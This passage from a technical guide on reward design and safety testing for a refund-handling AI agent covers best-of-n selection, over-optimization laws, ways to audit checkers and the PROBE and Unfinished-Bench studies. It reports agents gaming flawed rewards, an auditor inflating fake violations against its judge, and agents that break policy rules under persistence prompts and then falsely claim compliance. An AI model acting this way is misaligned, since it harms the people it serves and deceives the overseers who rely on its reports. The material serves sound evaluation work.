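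| Attempts, *n* | Weighted sum | Gate, perfect checker | Gate, checker misses one violation in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 0.25% | 1.2% |
| 16 | 56% | near 0 | 8% |
| 64 | 96% | near 0 | 27% |
| 1,000 | near 100% | near 0 | 99% |

With the imperfect checker, the gate at first makes violations rarer, but by *n* = 11 they are more common than in the original agent. A designer who tested only up to *n* = 4, where the rate is 2%, would conclude that the gate works. Comparing average scores would not reveal the problem either, because violating attempts average 0.10 under this gate and refusals average 0.76. The gate's formula is sound, so the remaining weakness is in the checker.

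One pool of attempts is enough to test every scheme, because changing the score doesn't change the attempts. In a pool of *N* attempts sorted from lowest score to highest, with ties broken at random, the *k*-th attempt wins a random draw of *n* with probability

$$\binom{k-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

Adding up these probabilities for the attempts with violations gives the winner's violation rate at any *n* up to *N*, but the pool has to be large. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove that a fault confined to the top-scoring share δ of attempts stays almost invisible until *n* is around 1/δ, and they warn against extending a rising curve beyond the size of the pool. For the missed violations, 1/δ is 200, so a pool of 100 attempts would contain none of them about 61% of the time.

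The test can also miss risky habits. Suppose a fifth of attempts prepare a draft refund, and the payment system pays out 3% of those drafts too early. A draft scores 0.80 and beats a refusal unless it is paid too early, in which case it loses. At *n* = 16, about 97% of winners are drafts and none contains a violation, so the scheme seems safe even though it selects for a risky habit. This happens under both the gate and the fixed penalty of 10. The shop can expose the risk by replaying each winning attempt many times from just before the agent prepared the draft.

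### What *n* measures

Picking the best of *n* changes how likely each kind of attempt is to be used. Researchers measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of how much more likely each chosen attempt has become. A common formula for it is

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This gives 0 at *n* = 1, 1.8 at *n* = 16, 3.2 at *n* = 64 and 5.9 at *n* = 1,000. Pressure therefore grows slowly, with each doubling of *n* eventually adding about 0.7.

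Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers had treated it as exact. The bound is close to the true divergence when the model rarely produces the same output twice and each output has its own score. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs. The divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however large *n* becomes, because the better output's probability can only rise from 50% to 100%. The kettle case is similar because the weighted sum gives only two scores. Its divergence is about 1.0 at *n* = 16 and can never exceed log 20, or 3.0, since the agent can at most go from paying in 5% of attempts to paying in all of them.

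A shop can't use the divergence to convert *n* into a number of training steps. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that reinforcement learning moves a model much further from its starting point than best-of-*n* does for the same improvement. The two methods looked more alike when compared at equal scores. A shop could therefore find the *n* at which the winners' average score matches the score it expects after training, and check those winners for violations. This is only a rough guide, because training can also find behaviour that the original agent almost never produces.

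### Over-optimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton's study is the standard reference on what happens as pressure rises. A large reward model, which they called the gold model, stood in for human judgment. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, then optimized language-model answers against a proxy and scored them with the gold model. The gold score first rose and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score under best-of-*n* followed

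$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at *d* = α/2β. They fitted this curve to data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. A penalty on divergence worked much like stopping early, because it did not improve the gold score available at a given divergence.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the missing link to the amount of data. With *M* comparisons behind the proxy and a divergence limit of *K*, the possible gain grows roughly as

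$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

In tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Once *K*, the amount of optimization, exceeds about log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons, further optimization brings little gain and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Doubling this limit therefore requires squaring the number of comparisons. The limit applies to a shop whose checker is a model trained on human comparisons, but not to one that uses a program to read the payment log, though that program can still contain a mistake.

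The fall at high pressure does not always occur. Gui and colleagues examined public sets of answers to mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following tasks, scored by many reward models, and found that declines were rare and occurred only in code generation. However, these sets had only 32 answers per question, so a violation that the checker misses in 0.5% of attempts would appear in only 15% of them. In an experiment with 256 answers per mathematics problem, changing the format of one reward model's input moved the peak from *n* = 64 to *n* = 4, after which accuracy fell by six points. A shop should therefore repeat the best-of-*n* test whenever it changes the checker's prompt.

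*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) explains such declines by comparing the highest-scoring correct and incorrect answers. At large *n*, an incorrect answer can get the top score if incorrect answers' scores vary enough, even if their average is lower. The gate with the imperfect checker is an extreme case because its violating attempts score either 0 or 1.00.

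Stronger agents can also exploit a flaw that weaker ones don't. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of different sizes on nine flawed rewards for traffic control, pandemic policy, an Atari game and blood-sugar control. Five of the rewards led to a drop in the true objective, and four of those drops were sudden. In one traffic task, small agents let a car merge onto a motorway, while larger ones stopped it on the slip road because this raised the average speed of the other cars. Four of the nine flaws were wrong weights, the problem a compliance score is most likely to have. Only one of those four caused a drop as agents grew, so a wrong weight isn't always harmful. But because the drops could be sudden, a good result with a small agent is weak evidence that a larger one will also do well.

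### Pairs that must never change places

Before training, the shop can also list pairs of attempts in which one is indisputably better and score both. The last row below compares averages over 100 attempts, because one pair of finished attempts can't show how a scheme treats risk. It assumes that the shop wouldn't accept a 1% chance of an unverified refund in exchange for one more procedural pass. Each cell gives the better option's score, then the worse option's. The final column uses the scheme that replaces the score with −*n* after *n* serious violations.

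| Better option | Worse option | Weighted sum | Gate | Fixed penalty of 10 | −*n* after violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the kettle customer | Pay the kettle customer | 0.76, 0.80 | 0.76, 0 | 0.76, −9.20 | 0.76, −1 |
| Verified refund, ten slips | Unverified refund, no slips | 0.60, 0.80 | 0.60, 0 | 0.60, −9.20 | 0.60, −1 |
| Refund a verified customer, seven slips | Refuse that customer | 0.72, 0.76 | 0.72, 0.76 | 0.72, 0.76 | 0.72, 0.76 |
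| One unverified refund | Two unverified refunds | 0.80, 0.80 | 0, 0 | −9.20, −9.20 | −1, −2 |
| 100 refusals | 100 drafts, one paid early | 0.76, 0.80 | 0.76, 0.79 | 0.76, 0.70 | 0.76, 0.78 |

The weighted sum gets none of the five right, and each of the other schemes fails at least two. All four score a needless refusal higher than a slightly clumsy refund. Changing the serious rule's penalty can't fix this, but a separate reward for issuing a refund that the customer is owed would. The whole list takes seconds to score, so the shop can rerun it after every policy change.

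### Editing a recorded attempt

Where the list of pairs tests the formula, edits test the checker. The designer takes a real record, changes one thing and reads the change in reward, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did with medical answers. For the refund agent, four edits would be useful:

- Delete the identity lookup from a good refund. The reward should fall by the full penalty for the serious rule.
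- Delete the lookup and add the sentence "I have verified your identity." The reward should fall by just as much.
- Add ten harmless lookups. The reward should not rise.
- Reword a message without changing its meaning. Any change in reward shows how noisy the checker is.

Repeating the first two edits on many records estimates how often the checker misses a violation. By the best-of-*n* calculation, the checker must miss no more than about 0.3% of violations to keep them below 1% of winners at *n* = 64 when 5% of attempts violate the rule. The shop would need about 950 edited records with no misses to be 95% confident that the miss rate is that low. Even then, a trained agent may find a way to mislead the checker that the edits did not include.

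### Counting violations during training

Once training starts, the shop should plot the rate of serious violations per hard case at every checkpoint, separately from the reward and for each level of severity. Including ordinary conversations would dilute the rate. Testing on more hard cases makes the results more informative when no violations are found, and it doesn't alter what the agent learns as long as the results stay out of the reward. Even so, finding no violations in 300 hard cases shows only that the true rate is probably below 1%.

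As the agent improves, its own attempts become less useful for testing the checker. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, study checkers for one requirement of a task that has others. A common way to test such a checker is to measure how often it scores a random success above a random failure, where 50% is no better than guessing. Even a perfect checker achieves only

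$$1 - \frac{q}{2}$$

where *q* is the share of failed attempts that met its requirement. If the refund agent learns to verify everyone but still gets amounts wrong, *q* approaches 1 and a perfect identity checker seems to be guessing. In a mathematics experiment, a format checker's result fell from 92% to 51% after training, although it still separated successes from answers in the wrong format almost perfectly.

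A team might respond by retraining the checker on the agent's latest attempts, which contain few examples of the violation the checker should catch. In Cieślak and Łubiński's experiment with ECG tasks, retraining on overall success made the checker worse at checking its own requirement in every paired comparison, but keeping old failures in the data prevented this. The shop should therefore save a fixed set of unverified refunds and run the checker on it at every checkpoint.

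A second checker that is not used in training should judge the same attempts. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a weak checker's reward can keep rising after an outside panel's score has levelled off.

They also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second checker. They sampled answers with the checklist in the model's prompt, then measured how much less likely the model was to produce those answers without it. This gap narrowed as the model learned the checklist's requirements. With weak checkers it stopped narrowing partway through training, and in all four runs it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's best point. For the refund agent, the gap could suggest when to stop training, but it can't show which rule the agent is breaking.

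If the shop uses the second checker to pick the best of 50 checkpoints, it may favour one whose violations that checker misses. The final audit then needs another checker or fresh human labels.

### An auditor that searches for violations

The shop knows about the kettle customer, but other hard cases may exist. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model, the auditor, to find them by playing a customer. The agent being tested books flights with eight tools under 20 policies, each with a severity of 0.5, 1, 2 or 4. The auditor sees only the conversation, while checkers read the full record, including tool calls. The auditor earns full credit for the first violation of a policy in a conversation, half for the second and none after that. It also earns credit for reaching new parts of the booking process, causing violations of rarely broken policies and sounding like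 a real customer.

The auditor has 4 billion parameters and the agent has 30 billion. The table shows how many of the 20 policies the agent broke at least once in 50 conversations under each method. Fixed programs scored all violations.

| Method | Policies broken at least once |
|---|---|
| Fixed scripts | 5% |
| Untrained auditor, 30 billion parameters | 35% |
| The same auditor with example conversations | 45% |
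| PROBE, best trained auditors | 55% |
| Fixed scripts written with knowledge of each policy's trigger | 55% |
| Ordinary simulated customer who tries to complete a booking | 60% |

Training clearly helped, and the auditor also exposed 40% of the policies in an agent from another model family, compared with 5% for fixed scripts. But a cooperative simulated customer, also with 30 billion parameters, found one more policy than PROBE just by trying to book a flight. The trained auditors seldom got the agent past searching. In one evaluation, the agent made 461 searches, three bookings and no cancellations, so it had little chance to break several of the most serious policies. A refund auditor with the same habit would discuss refunds at length but rarely get the agent to the point of paying one. The shop should run both kinds of simulated customer and report how often each got the agent as far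 as the refund tool.

PROBE's auditor also learned to exploit its reward. During training, a language model judged four policies, including one that requires confirmation before a change. On a sample of 207 examples, the judge matched human labels only 39.6% of the time, and none of the confirmation violations it reported was real. Under GRPO, the number of confirmation violations it reported rose from 133 to 302 over the course of training, and a program that read the tool calls confirmed none of them. Rescoring with programs lowered the best result only from 60% to 55%, but a team that relied on the judge would have thought it was finding a growing number of serious violations.

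### Agents told to finish the job

Instructions to keep working can also make agents break more rules. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 97 workplace scenarios, such as paying a grant that lacks a required signature. In one version an internal document contains a rule against the action, in another the user states the rule, and a third has no rule and permits the action. When there is a rule, the agent can complete the job only by breaking it, and nobody is available to approve an exception. The best compliant result is then to do part of the work, stop and report.

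Some runs added persistence, meaning the agent was instructed to see the task through and automatically told to continue, up to six times, whenever it stopped early. Programs identified violations from the tool logs and the final state. Across 12 open models and 13,968 runs, including control runs, average violation rates were as follows.

| Where the rule appears | Without persistence | With persistence |
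|---|---|---|
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| User's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |

In 98.3% of the document-rule violations with persistence, the agent had seen the rule in a tool result before it first used a work tool. One model found that a grant payment had only one of the two required signatures. It stopped twice, then paid through an emergency option meant for payments the bank had returned, and reported that it had followed the documentation. When the user stated the same rule, the same model refused through six reminders.

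Models differed widely. With persistence, gpt-oss-120b broke document rules in 89.7% of runs and GLM 5.3 in 1.0%. GLM 5.3 took the same action in 94.3% of runs where no rule forbade it, so it was not simply inactive. The refund agent's test needs the same kind of control, in which a customer with the same damaged kettle can prove their identity.

A team that counted violations from its agent's own final reports would miss many of them. In a sample of 20 violations that occurred only with persistence, Gemma 4 26B falsely reported compliance in 12.

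Lee and colleagues trained no models, so their results don't show which reward would make an agent more likely to break a rule. They do show that the starting violation rate, 5% in the best-of-*n* example, depends on the instructions. The shop should measure that rate with the deployed agent's own prompt, the identity rule in the policy document where the agent will find it, and any automatic reminders switched on.
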